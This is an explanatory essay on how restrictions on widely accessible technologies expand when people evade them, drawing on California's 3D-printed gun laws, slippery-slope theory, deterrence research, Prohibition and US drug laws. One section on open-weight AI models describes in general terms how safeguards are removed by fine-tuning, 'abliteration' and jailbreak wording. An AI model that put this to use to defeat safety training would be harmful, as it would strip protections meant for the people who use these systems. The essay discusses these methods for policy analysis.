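# Enforcement creep when governments try to suppress widely accessible technologies

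## What enforcement creep is and how to recognise it

Enforcement creep is the expansion of a restriction, because people were evading it, to cover new people, objects or helpers, or to add new penalties or monitoring. It is most visible where a government tries to suppress something that people can copy or make for themselves, such as liquor, drugs, pirated music, encryption software, home-made guns and, more recently, AI models that anyone can download.

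California's gun laws are an example of enforcement creep. On 26 September 2023 the governor signed a law against sharing the digital files that 3D printers and computer-controlled milling machines use to make guns. *Assembly Bill No. 1089* (LegiScan, 2023) sets a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation for knowingly giving such a file to anyone in California outside a short list of licensed makers and public bodies. It also restricts printers, but only those with the "sole or primary function" of making guns. Exactly three years later the governor signed a law covering nearly every 3D printer on sale. *AB 2047* (GovBuddy, 2026) bars the sale of any printer that cannot check each file before printing and refuse those that would produce a gun. According to *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026), the law exempts existing machines and printers used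 only to make film and stage props. The sales ban will start only if ASTM International, a private standards body, publishes a workable standard by July 2029.

### Five dimensions of growth

A restriction can grow in several ways at once. We can use five dimensions to compare restrictions as different as a liquor ban and a software rule, and California's laws illustrate each dimension. The items dated 2025 come from a California Department of Justice bulletin.

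- Who can be punished: in 2025 the state made it a crime to facilitate another person's unlawful gun-making, so a helper now risks prosecution as well as the maker.
- What is covered: the rule on machines went from printers built mainly for guns in 2023 to printers in general in 2026.
- How severe the penalties are: the 2025 changes extended ten-year bans on having guns and ammunition to people with convictions for further firearm offences.
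- Which third parties must police: the 2026 law gives printer manufacturers the job of fitting the block.
- How far ordinary people are monitored: software would examine every file that the owner of a new printer tries to print, whether a vase or a rifle part.

These dimensions need not change together. In June 2026 the printer bill still contained a new misdemeanour for disabling the block in order to make guns, a state list of approved models and a $25,000 civil penalty, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). Legislators removed the misdemeanour and the list over the summer, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show. They also removed the civil penalty and the exemption for industrial printers, as Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) reported. Within a few weeks the bill's penalties had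 become milder and its coverage wider, which a single score for "toughness" would have hidden.

### A three-part test

Laws expand for many reasons, and most expansions are not creep. A later measure counts as enforcement creep if it meets three conditions:

1. Its supporters justify it by pointing to evasion of the earlier measure.
2. It reaches people or objects that the earlier measure left alone, or adds penalties or monitoring that the earlier measure lacked.
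3. It was not part of the original decision.

The printer law clearly meets the second and third conditions. In 2023 the legislature had regulated only machines made mainly for guns, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis called a limiting device on machines that can make other things "a new step".

The first condition is harder to judge because the bill's supporters justified it in different ways. Everytown for Gun Safety, the campaign group that sponsored the bill, argued from evasion. It said that California's recent laws had "focused on prohibition and deterrence" and that the state now had to intervene at the manufacturing stage, and it listed a series of arrests of people who were printing guns in spite of those laws. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, argued mainly from harm, citing Everytown's finding that recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose by 1,000 percent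 between 2020 and 2024. The signing statement, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026), likewise presented the package as an answer to "emerging threats from new technologies".

In almost every case, a new measure could be a response to growing harm rather than enforcement creep. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether lawmakers would have wanted the new measure if the old one had never existed. They might well have if the product had simply become cheaper and more dangerous. But if the argument for the new measure is that people are getting around the old one, lawmakers could not have made that argument without the old measure.

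The Californian figures are inconclusive. Ghost guns are firearms without serial numbers, usually made without a licence from a parts kit, a milling machine or a printer. State figures in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026) show that police recovered 17% fewer of them as crime guns in 2025 than a year earlier, and 37% fewer than in 2021. Everytown's rising count covers only printed guns, and in major cities rather than one state. Both trends can be real if makers switched from kits to printers while the total fell. That switch would be displacement, a form of evasion in which a banned activity shifts to another product, place or method after enforcement. But the two sets of figures differ too much in scope to prove it. On balance, the printer law looks mainly like enforcement creep, with some real concern about harm.

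Under the third condition, delayed provisions don't count as enforcement creep. If ASTM publishes its standard and the sales ban begins around the end of the decade, the ban won't be creep, because legislators decided on it in 2026.

Ordinary updating also differs from creep. The 2026 law allows the state's Department of Justice to revise its technical requirements whenever ASTM revises the standard, which keeps an existing rule working on the products it already covers. Some changes are harder to classify. Before 2023 California already restricted milling machines built mainly for making guns, and the 2023 law added printers of the same kind. That was updating if the aim was to treat similar machines alike, but a small case of creep if the reason was that gunmakers had switched from mills to printers. The text of a statute seldom shows which reason applied, so the evidence has to come from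 what its supporters argued at the time.

### How it differs from function creep

Function creep, an older and much more common term, differs from enforcement creep. It means reusing data or powers for a purpose other than the one that justified them. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops noticed that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase but nobody had analysed it. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore disputable change in a data-processing system's "proper activity".

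Under that definition, the change is one of kind rather than degree, and the people responsible do not acknowledge it as such, so the debate it calls for does not take place. Koops's *The Concept of Function Creep*, in its longer abstract, uses this lack of acknowledgement to distinguish function creep from plain innovation. It also explains why the term is a reproach. A critic who uses it claims that a series of small, similar-looking steps has added up to a change of kind.

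Eurodac, the European Union's database of asylum seekers' personal and biometric data, is a standard example. Privacy International's *The EURODAC debate* accused the authorities of putting this information to new uses, breaking promises they had made when they collected it. Governments can also extend legal powers beyond their original purpose. Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022) opens with an official committee on terrorism that thought it "hardly thinkable" to extend terrorism law's surveillance powers to serious crime in general.

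Function creep begins when someone finds a second use for a tool that works, and it can happen without anyone evading anything. Enforcement creep starts with a rule that is failing. It is also usually more open, because legislators debate it and vote on it. The California Assembly, for example, gave the printer bill its final approval by 60 votes to 18.

Enforcement creep and function creep can follow one another. For example, if a later government used the file check in every printer to block copies of patented spare parts, that would be function creep built on enforcement creep.

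One objection to Koops is that the idea of a "proper activity" assumes too much. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues that repurposing is how algorithmic systems normally operate. The objection is weaker for enforcement creep, because the starting point is the dated text of a law, which anyone can compare with the next law.

### What makes a technology widely accessible

Gun control traditionally relied on a chokepoint, a stage of supply with so few firms or sites that controlling them controls most of the flow. Licensed factories made the guns and stamped them with serial numbers, and licensed dealers sold them. A technology is widely accessible to the extent that it has no such stage. Four features matter most:

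- Cheap copying, as with music files and software, where each user can become a distributor at almost no cost.
- Home production. In early 2026 investigators in San Jose found a teenager with two 3D printers and 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns.
- Common ingredients. Cooks can make methamphetamine from a decongestant in ordinary cold remedies, and a government cannot ban a household medicine as easily as it can ban the drug.
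- Many suppliers, so that closing one merely sends customers to the next.

Few technologies have all four. Printing a gun takes a file, a 3D printer and plastic. The file costs nothing to copy and the plastic is easy to get, but comparatively few companies make the printers, which partly explains why California's legislators ended up targeting the printers.

### Open-weight models

An AI language model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe the weights as the parameters that define how the model behaves. During training, the developer's computers process vast amounts of text and adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting what comes next. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers, does a long series of calculations on them using the weights, and turns the result back into words.

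A closed model runs on the developer's servers, so the company can refuse a request, cut off a user or withdraw the model altogether. When a developer releases an open-weight model, it publishes the model's weights, and anyone with enough computing power can run and alter them. Calling most of these releases "open source" would be misleading, because developers commonly withhold the training data or the full code.

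Once the file is public, nobody can recall it. People can keep copying it and passing it on, and a copy on a private disk works without contact with the developer. Licence terms help little. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight models, even though Meta's licence prohibited this.

The developer also can't lock the safeguards in place. A model refuses dangerous requests because of how training set its weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them. The usual method is fine-tuning, a short further round of training on new examples, which costs very little compared with the original training. Another method, "abliteration", finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edits the weights to suppress it. Users can also jailbreak a model by wording their requests to get around the safeguards, which requires no change to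 the weights. Users sometimes weaken a model's safety training by accident while adapting it to a harmless task.

These alterations are routine. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel counted thousands of versions without safeguards on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Hundreds were based on gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025 after delaying it for extra safety tests. OpenAI had planned for the removal of the safeguards. In those tests it trained the model to carry out malicious tasks, and it concluded that the release would not add substantially to the danger from models already available.

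The hardware a user needs depends mainly on the number of weights, because a computer has to hold them in memory to run the model at a useful speed. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. At two bytes per weight, a model with 1.5 billion weights takes up 3 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to half a byte lowers quality somewhat but brings the total below 1 gigabyte, which an ordinary laptop or a recent phone can handle. A model 400 times larger, with 600 billion weights, needs 1,200 gigabytes, or 300 after the same rounding. Graphics cards for home computers hold a few tens of gigabytes at most, so a model of that size needs a server with several data-centre chips or an exceptionally well-equipped workstation, and many users will rent the capacity from a cloud company. This matters for enforcement because a government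 can assign duties to a cloud company as an intermediary, a business between maker and user, whereas someone running a small model on their own laptop has no intermediary left once the download is complete.

### The question and three rival answers

Five earlier efforts can provide evidence on how often evasion turns a narrow restriction into a broad one, and whether restrictions on open-weight models would go the same way: alcohol and drug prohibition, controls on methamphetamine ingredients, copyright enforcement against file-sharing, export controls on encryption software, and laws on printed guns. The sample is skewed because historians write more about prohibitions that were evaded and then expanded than about narrow rules that worked. The five cases are therefore better evidence of how escalation works than of how common it is.

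One answer is that bans normally escalate. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* cites the work of the economist Sanford Ikeda, who has analysed how state intervention in the economy inherently tends to expand. If that holds for bans, restrictions should grow along most of the five dimensions in nearly every case, and reversals should be rare.

A second answer is that escalation depends on conditions. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) describes an enforcement-need slippery slope, in which adopting a ban creates a majority for harsher enforcement that did not exist before. This requires a particular spread of opinion among voters. On this view, escalation should vary from case to case with identifiable factors, such as how visible the evasion is or how well the people who would bear the burden can organise.

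The third answer is that controls on a few firms can stay limited to those firms. Where most of the supply passes through a chokepoint, a government can get much of what it wants without pursuing users. The printer laws assume this will work. New York adopted one in May 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that its requirement, too, can be delayed if experts find that the technology is not yet feasible. The argument has some appeal for AI because few companies can afford to train the largest models. It is weaker once a model is released, because copies no longer pass through the company that made it.

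## Why a ban that is easy to evade invites tougher enforcement

A lightly enforced ban can be less stable than either no ban or a harsh one, because some of the people who opposed it will vote to tighten it once it is law. This is the core of the enforcement-need slippery slope, which Volokh illustrates with marijuana. Suppose the drug is legal, and a legislature can leave it legal, ban it with light enforcement, or ban it with intrusive searches and strict penalties. Some voters think a ban would be slightly unwise but an ignored ban would be very unwise, because it teaches people that they can break laws with impunity. These voters would prefer no ban, but if there is one, they want the police to enforce it.

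These voters have "multi-peaked" preferences: they like both ends of a range better than the middle. When every voter's preferences have a single peak, the middle option usually wins. Volokh illustrates this with street cameras. Suppose 30% of voters want no cameras, 40% want cameras without stored footage or face recognition, and 30% want cameras with both. The moderates can vote with the enthusiasts to install the cameras, then with the sceptics to block stored footage and face recognition. As long as nobody's views change, the moderates can support the first step with little risk that it will lead to the second.

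### A worked example

This table uses invented figures to show how a minority with multi-peaked preferences can move an electorate from no ban to a strict one.

| Voters | Share | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm opponents | 20% | No ban | Lax ban | Strict ban |
| Law-and-order opponents | 25% | No ban | Strict ban | Lax ban |
| Moderates | 25% | Lax ban | No ban | Strict ban |
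| Hardliners | 30% | Strict ban | Lax ban | No ban |

In a direct vote between no ban and a strict ban, the strict ban loses by 30 to 70, since only the hardliners prefer it. A lax ban beats no ban by 55 to 45, because both moderates and hardliners prefer it. Once the lax ban is in force, someone proposes making it strict. The moderates vote against this, but the law-and-order opponents now side with the hardliners, and the strict ban wins by 55 to 45. The electorate now has a policy that 70% of voters like less than no ban, even though no one's preferences have changed.

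But the same 70% would vote for repeal. That would restore the original position, from which the lax ban could win again, creating what theorists call a Condorcet cycle. The slippery slope argument therefore holds only if something obstructs repeal.

Volokh's marijuana example has such an obstacle. He assumes that any change in the law needs 55% support, because a bill must pass two chambers and the executive may veto it. With his numbers, the lax ban and then the strict ban each get 60%, while repeal gets 50% and fails. The same requirement would not block repeal in the invented example, because any threshold low enough to let through two votes of 55% would also let through a repeal with 70%. The obstacle there has to make repeal harder to pass than the other changes.

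Several things could prevent repeal. A ban may be part of a constitution, which is harder to amend than an ordinary law. The politicians who control the agenda may never schedule a vote. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman point to the cost of reversing a policy, which can make it harder to undo than to adopt. Opinion may also shift. If the law-and-order opponents came to prefer a strict ban to no ban, support for repeal would drop from 70% to 45%, and the strict ban would be secure.

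### Why opinion may harden

Volokh gives several reasons why people might come to favour enforcing a law they never much wanted. One is resentment of people who get away with breaking it, which distracts from whether the law was a good idea. Another is that a ban changes who the offenders are. Law-abiding marijuana dealers leave the business and criminals replace them, while some otherwise law-abiding users quit or hide their use. The typical dealer or user voters see is then less sympathetic, so harsh treatment seems more reasonable.

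Support for tougher enforcement also comes from general rules of thumb. People who think most laws are good may assume that more enforcement is usually better than less. They also tend to admire persistence, so a failing policy can look like a reason to try harder. Politicians have an added reason not to retreat, since it looks weak and amounts to admitting a mistake. It is easier for them to say that the idea was sound but the enforcement was too weak.

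Volokh's historical example is William Howard Taft, the former US president who became chief justice. Taft opposed national alcohol prohibition before it passed because he thought it would be difficult or impossible to enforce. As a judge, he was willing to uphold warrantless wiretaps and to let state and federal governments both prosecute the same person for the same crime.

Volokh presents these habits of mind as familiar but does not measure how common they are. He also notes that persistence can start to look foolish, and that flagrant violations of Prohibition led many people to favour its repeal. Widespread evasion can therefore turn opinion against a law as well as against the people who break it.

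Lawmakers may try to solve a problem with a second law without understanding that the first law caused it. Rizzo and Whitman describe how a ceiling on retail prices can lead producers to cut output, after which consumers who want more of the product vote to control the prices of its ingredients as well. The voters only have to dislike the shortage and believe that another control would relieve it. Likewise, evasion of a ban leads to tougher enforcement if enough people believe, rightly or wrongly, that tougher enforcement would work.

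### What evasion does to the threat of punishment

The usual starting point is the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. If an offender has a 1 in 100 chance of paying a $1,000 fine, the expected penalty is $10. If a new technology lets people commit the offence at home and the chance falls to 1 in 10,000, the expected penalty falls to 10 cents. To bring it back to $10, the legislature would have to raise the fine to $100,000.

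Few people could pay such a fine for printing a part or copying a file. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) makes the general point that when offenders can't pay large fines, the state has to fall back on prison and other costly punishments. Prison sentences would have to rise steeply too, with one month becoming 100 months, or more than eight years.

Evidence on real offenders strongly suggests that a legislature can restore the threat more effectively by catching more people than by raising the penalty, though in theory both work equally well. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes in *Deterrence* that the certainty of being caught deters people, rather than the severity of the punishment. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's earlier work by the US Justice Department's research agency, NIJ, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly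 more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

Nagin relies on five studies in particular, and four of them test what happens when the threatened punishment gets worse:

- Helland and Tabarrok studied California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. They compared people who had two strikes with similar people who had stood trial for a second strike but ended up with a lesser conviction. Arrest rates were about 20% lower among those with two strikes, but the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.
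- Raphael and Ludwig examined a programme in Richmond, Virginia, that moved gun cases against people with felony records to federal courts, where sentences were much longer. They found no apparent deterrent effect.
- Lee and McCrary looked for a sudden drop in offending in Florida at age 18, when adult courts and their heavier penalties take over. The drop was tiny and statistically indistinguishable from zero.
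- Hjalmarsson found that young men who reached the age of adult responsibility thought they were more likely to go to jail for stealing a car, by 5.2 percentage points on average. There was no convincing sign that they committed fewer crimes.

In the remaining study, Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski ran a randomised trial of ways to make people pay overdue court fines. The imminent threat of even a short time in jail worked very well, an effect they called "the miracle of the cells". Nagin concludes that certainty deters only if something unpleasant follows, though it need not be severe. He also infers that punishment has diminishing returns, so lengthening a short sentence can change behaviour but lengthening a long one achieves little or nothing.

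One possible explanation is that people who are arrested can lose their standing, their job prospects and their family's good opinion, whatever sentence a court later imposes. Making the sentence ten times as severe would do little to change those losses.

The policies that Nagin favours mostly involve more police officers, or sending them to places where crime is common, but patrols do nothing to deter someone from copying a file at home. To make detection more certain when people make or copy banned things at home, a government has to monitor what ordinary people do on their own machines, or require third parties who can see it to report it. These measures have a better chance of working than longer sentences, which are easy to enact but unlikely to help much. If lawmakers try longer sentences first and evasion continues, that failure can become an argument for monitoring.

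### When enforcement makes the trade richer

A ban on goods that people sell is more complicated, because enforcement also affects their price. In an economic model of illegal drugs by Becker and colleagues, many suppliers compete, so the price just covers their costs. Those costs include hiding the drugs, losing some to the police and risking punishment. Tougher enforcement raises these costs, suppliers pass the increase on, and users buy less.

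What happens to total spending depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity sold changes when the price rises by 1%. For small changes, the relationship is:

percentage change in spending = (1 + elasticity) × percentage change in cost

Estimates of the price elasticity of demand for illegal drugs centre on about −0.5, which means that a 10% price rise reduces the quantity bought by about 5%. Suppose enforcement raises suppliers' costs by 10% and prices rise in proportion. Users who once bought 1,000 doses at $10 each, for $10,000, now buy about 950 at $11 and spend about $10,450. Enforcement has reduced drug use, but the trade takes in about 4.5% more money.

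If demand responded more strongly to price, with an elasticity of −1.5, the same rise in costs would reduce spending by 5%. The earlier result therefore depends on buyers being reluctant to give up the product and on enforcement raising the price, which can be tested against the history of drug prices. Becker and colleagues say that no reliable estimates of the elasticity exist because data on illegal sales are scarce. They also say that demand for addictive goods responds more in the long run than in the short run.

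In a competitive trade, the extra money all goes into costs, so the average supplier is no richer. But harsher punishment leads suppliers to spend more on avoiding detection, and those who succeed earn more, because the higher price has to compensate suppliers for the risk of being caught. The government's spending also keeps growing, because the number of cases falls only slowly. A policy can thus work in the narrow sense that people use less of the drug, yet leave a trade with more revenue and better-hidden suppliers. Officials can cite both as reasons for a bigger budget or wider powers.

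Becker and colleagues calculate that if the price elasticity of demand for drugs is about −0.5, a war on drugs is worthwhile only if the harm that drug use does to others is more than twice its value to users. They argue that legalising a drug and taxing it heavily could reduce consumption more than even an efficient prohibition would, with the police pursuing only suppliers who evade the tax.

The model fits free files badly. When strangers exchange a song or a design for a gun part at no charge, there is no price for enforcement to push up, and so no growing revenue to pay for evasion or attract new suppliers. People may share the file out of conviction or habit, and one person who keeps sharing can supply everyone else.

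One part of the model still applies. Becker and colleagues define the full price of a drug as the money price plus whatever inconvenience or punishment the government imposes on users. A free file has no money price, so its full price is just the inconvenience and the risk of punishment. Anyone who wants to discourage copying must therefore make the file harder to find or threaten the people who download it, as the record companies did when they sued file-sharers. Printed guns and very large AI models are mixed cases, because the file is free but the printer or the computing power is not.

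### Who gains, and who is easy to reach

Enforcement also creates organisations with an interest in more of it. The best evidence comes from civil forfeiture, which allows American police to seize property they suspect is connected to crime, often without the owner being convicted. Baicker and Jacobson (2004), in *Finders Keepers*, found that police seize more when they can keep the proceeds, although local governments take back part of the gain. *To Serve and Collect* found that where officials could more easily keep forfeiture revenue, arrests of Black and Hispanic people for drugs, drunk driving and prostitution rose with the local budget deficit, as did the related seizures.

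Both studies concern how police use powers they already have. Neither shows police persuading legislators to pass broader laws, which enforcement creep would require, though an agency that depends on income from seizures has an obvious reason to try. That motive is weaker where there is little to seize, as with people who give files away. Contractors may matter more in those cases. A company that sells file-checking software would gain customers from a law like California's, which requires a check in every new 3D printer. It therefore has a reason to tell legislators that the technology is ready, whether or not its lobbying affects the outcome.

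The other institutional cause is that regulators can police a few intermediaries more easily than many users. If a million people get a banned file through ten internet providers, and each person's chance of detection is 1 in 10,000, the police will catch about 100 of them. A regulator can inspect all ten providers every year. Each provider has an address, assets and a business to lose, so even a modest fine is a credible threat. The expected-penalty arithmetic and Nagin's evidence on certainty both support putting the duty on the providers.

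Volokh describes a small example of this, which he admits he did not foresee. He wrote a newspaper article in favour of cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. Readers pointed out that drivers could wear floppy hats and large sunglasses to make the photographs useless as evidence. The government would then probably fine the car's registered owner, whoever was driving, because the licence plate identifies the owner. Many people would have thought it unfair, before the cameras, to punish one person for another's offence, but some of them might change their minds once disguised drivers were escaping tickets.

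Volokh considers owner liability fair for minor traffic offences. For people who disagree, he suggests prohibiting owner liability in the law that authorises the cameras. This would not bind a later legislature, but it might carry some moral or political weight.

Duties on intermediaries can also make the next restriction easier to impose. Volokh calls this a cost-lowering slippery slope. His example is gun registration, which would give the government a list of owners and perhaps the legal grounds to search their homes if it later banned the guns. An internet provider that has installed a filter for one kind of file can likewise add another with little extra work. But intermediaries put up some resistance to new duties, since ten companies can organise far more easily than a million users can.

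### Objections to slippery-slope arguments

Critics of slippery slope arguments object that almost any law could lead to a worse one, so a person who took every such warning seriously would oppose all government. Volokh accepts much of this. A society that creates a police department risks arming it, and some armed police forces have ended up serving a police state, but people accept the risk because they need the police. A slippery slope argument therefore has to show how likely the later step is and how bad it would be, not only that it could happen.

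He also defines a slippery slope broadly, as any case where one decision materially raises the probability that other people will make another, through any mechanism. That definition suits a voter deciding whether to support a bill, who has reason to worry about every mechanism, but it is too broad for measuring enforcement creep because it includes changes unrelated to evasion.

A related objection is that future legislators can decline to pass a strict ban if it would be a mistake. Rizzo and Whitman reply that the first decision can change the costs and benefits that later legislators face, and that different people may make the later decision. In the voting example, the moderates always oppose the strict ban, but after the first vote they no longer have enough votes to prevent it.

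The objection that later decision-makers may know better is harder to answer. A measure that looked excessive when the ban began may be justified once the product has become more dangerous, and someone who calls it a slide is favouring the earlier judgment over the later one. Rizzo and Whitman respond that people can still care about the circumstances their decisions create. That is a good reason to think ahead, but it does not make the later decision wrong, so a restriction can meet every condition for enforcement creep and still be good policy.

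Many first steps also go no further. Most voters may have single-peaked preferences, meaning they like a policy less the further it is from their favorite, or courts may refuse to allow the next step. Rizzo and Whitman point out that warning people about the slide may itself prevent it, because those who believe the warning may never take the first step. Volokh says only that the danger may be high enough to matter in "many (though far from all)" real situations. He adds that if moderates vote down a useful measure for fear of what might follow, everyone loses its benefits. Firm constitutional limits can help, since people who trust the courts to block a total ban have less reason to fight a modest restriction.

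When a stricter law follows a milder one, the order does not prove that the first caused the second. In 1993 the vice chairwoman of the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, said there was no "slippery slope" from its concern about minors' access to cigarette machines to a total ban on smoking in public places. In 2000 the commission banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. Volokh quotes reports of both events, but the commission might have made the same decision if it had never regulated cigarette machines. He concedes that it is often hard to tell whether one law led to another, and recommends detailed histories of cases where milder laws led to stricter ones, along with case studies of situations where this seemed plausible but did not happen.

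## Alcohol and drug prohibition in the United States

National prohibition of alcohol began in January 1920 and lasted almost fourteen years, but drinking was never a federal crime. The Eighteenth Amendment banned making, selling and transporting liquor, which Congress defined in the *Volstead Act* (1920) as any drink containing at least 0.5 percent alcohol. Under the act, a first conviction for making or selling liquor carried a fine of up to $1,000 or up to six months in prison. A second carried a fine and between one month and five years in prison.

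People could keep liquor at home and drink it there with family and genuine guests, although they had to prove, if challenged, that they had acquired it lawfully. A judge could issue a warrant to search a private home only if someone was illegally selling liquor there or using part of it for business. The University of Illinois Library's *Amendments & Statutes* adds that the act allowed home manufacture as well as medical and religious use.

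The act also imposed obligations on third parties. Doctors needed a permit to prescribe liquor and could prescribe a patient no more than a pint of spirits every ten days. Pharmacists had to cancel each prescription after filling it and keep a record. The act also banned advertising or selling equipment or recipes intended for making liquor illegally, a rule much like California's restriction on gun files. Congress included these rules from the start, so they were not enforcement creep.

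Congress first amended the Volstead Act in November 1921. The amendment stopped doctors from prescribing beer, which supporters of Prohibition saw as a loophole. This was a small case of enforcement creep, but the amendment also limited enforcement by making it a misdemeanour for a federal officer to search a home without a warrant.

### Searches, wiretaps and longer sentences

Bootleggers depended on cars and telephones, and the Supreme Court allowed federal agents to search the cars and tap the telephones without a warrant. In September 1921 an agent in Grand Rapids, Michigan, posed as a furniture-company employee and arranged to buy three cases of whiskey from George Carroll, John Kiro and another man. The sellers never delivered. In December, agents patrolling the road from Detroit recognised Carroll and Kiro's car, stopped it and found 68 bottles behind the upholstery.

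In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions and allowed officers to search cars for illegal liquor without a warrant, because a driver can leave the area before an officer has time to get one. The defence lawyers had warned that officers could stop every vehicle on the road if finding liquor could justify a search afterwards. The Court limited this power by requiring probable cause, meaning a reasonable belief, based on what the officers knew before the search, that the car was carrying illegal liquor.

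Three years later, in *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Court considered a liquor conspiracy in Washington State. Agents had tapped the conspirators' phone lines from the basement of an office building and from public streets. The Court held that this was not a search under the Fourth Amendment because the agents had not trespassed on the defendants' property. It also held that the evidence was admissible in federal court even though wiretapping was a crime in Washington State, but added that Congress could exclude such evidence.

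These rulings affected every driver and telephone user, so they expanded monitoring well beyond bootleggers. They only partly meet the test for enforcement creep, because the judges were interpreting the Constitution and had no duty to make a failing ban work. The Court overturned the wiretap ruling in 1967 and required warrants, according to the Bill of Rights Institute's *Olmstead v. United States*. But more than ninety years after the ban ended, police still rely on *Carroll* when they search cars, mostly for things other than liquor, which is closer to function creep.

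The clearest case of enforcement creep came in 1929. Federal courts had so many liquor cases that they held "bargain days", when defendants pleaded guilty in return for a light fine or a short sentence. The encyclopedia entry *National Prohibition Act (1919)* reports that two-thirds of the people convicted under the Volstead Act received only a fine. The United Press Association's *Reaching After Big Bootlegger* reported that Senator Wesley Jones proposed much higher maximum penalties because rich bootleggers were escaping with light fines and brief terms.

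The Jones Act (*An Act To amend the National Prohibition Act, as amended and supplemented*, 1929) set a single maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and five years in prison for illegally making, selling or moving liquor. For a first offence of selling liquor, the maximum fine and prison term both rose tenfold. Time's *Prohibition* noted that a minor first offence, previously a misdemeanour, was now a felony. Congress tried to soften this by telling judges to distinguish "casual or slight violations" from habitual or commercial ones.

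The courts were imposing small fines because they could not try everyone, and raising the maximum penalty did not give them more time. By 1930 federal prisons held nearly twice as many people as they had room for. People kept breaking the law, and enforcement began to decline as the Depression set in.

Prohibition also became more dangerous for drinkers. Bootleggers were redistilling industrial alcohol, which manufacturers had to make undrinkable, so from 1927 federal officials required more poison in it. Some people drank it anyway and died.

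### How far Prohibition reduced drinking

Nobody recorded illegal sales, so economists have estimated alcohol consumption from its effects. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. They estimate that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60 or 70% within several years. Consumption was virtually the same just after repeal as in the last years of the ban, and took years more to return to its pre-Prohibition level.

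That pattern suggests the ban worked well briefly and moderately well thereafter. It does not show how much of the fall the ban caused, because drinking had been declining before 1920 and other policies were changing too. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) compared death rates from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking often causes, across states and over time. It found that constitutional prohibition reduced cirrhosis by about 10 to 20%, while earlier state bans had little effect.

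Miron's earlier paper, *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (1999), was more sceptical. It concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. It suggested that drinkers may not have cared much about price, that the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or that prices may not have risen much because evading police and taxes cost sellers little. Some data supported the last explanation. If it is right, enforcement in the 1920s did little to raise sellers' costs and therefore prices, which is the first step in Becker, Murphy and Grossman's model.

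Together, the estimates indicate that drinking fell, but by less than the early figures suggest and much less than the amendment's supporters had hoped. Voters could see the failures more easily than the decline in drinking. *From Prohibition to Regulation*, an article in the *Milbank Quarterly*, describes a law that people broke widely and openly, with alcohol easy to get in most of the country.

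Repeal came less than five years after the Jones Act. Some states had already stopped helping to enforce Prohibition, including New York, which repealed its own enforcement law in 1923. Congress legalised weak beer in the spring of 1933, when the Depression had made liquor taxes look attractive, and the states ratified the Twenty-first Amendment that December. A constitutional ban is about the hardest kind of American law to repeal, but this one was repealed once evasion had turned enough voters against it. The escalation Volokh describes can therefore continue for several years, through courts and legislatures, and still end in the repeal of the original ban.

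### Federal drug law since 1914

Federal drug prohibition began with a tax law, the Harrison Act of 1914, which required anyone who produced or distributed opium- or coca-based drugs to register, pay a tax and keep records. Doctors could still prescribe these drugs in the course of their practice. In 1919 the Supreme Court decided that this did not cover supplying addicts simply to maintain their habit, which turned the law into a ban for many users.

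Penalties then rose, fell, rose again and fell somewhat:

| Year | Law | Main change for offenders |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Harrison Act | Up to 5 years in prison, with no minimum |
| 1951 | Boggs Act | 2–5 years for a first offence, 5–10 for a second, 10–20 after that |
| 1956 | Narcotic Control Act | Sellers face 5–20 years for a first offence and 10–40 for later ones |
| 1970 | Comprehensive Drug Abuse Prevention and Control Act | Nearly all the minimums disappear |
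| 1986 | Anti-Drug Abuse Act | New minimums of 5 and 10 years, set by the weight of the drug |
| 1988 | Anti-Drug Abuse Act | The minimums extend to conspirators, and to people who merely possess more than 5 grams of crack |
| 2010 | Fair Sentencing Act | Crack minimums require a larger amount, and the minimum for possessing crack goes |
| 2018 | First Step Act | Shorter minimums for some repeat offenders |

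The Boggs Act, formally *Public Law 255* (1951), lengthened drug sentences and barred judges from granting repeat offenders probation or suspended sentences. In import cases, a jury could convict on possession alone unless the defendant explained it satisfactorily. The Volstead Act had used a similar presumption, but with an exception for liquor kept at home.

Five years later the House Committee on Ways and Means, in *Narcotic Control Act of 1956* (1956), asked for "more effective means" of eradicating a trade that the earlier laws had not stopped. It cited an official estimate of 60,000 addicts, who each spent about $10 a day, for a total of $219 million a year. The committee proposed tougher sentences for sellers, with no probation or parole. For people who only possessed drugs, it proposed keeping the minimum sentences and doubling the maximums. According to the National Library of Medicine,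 the final act also allowed the death penalty for selling to juveniles.

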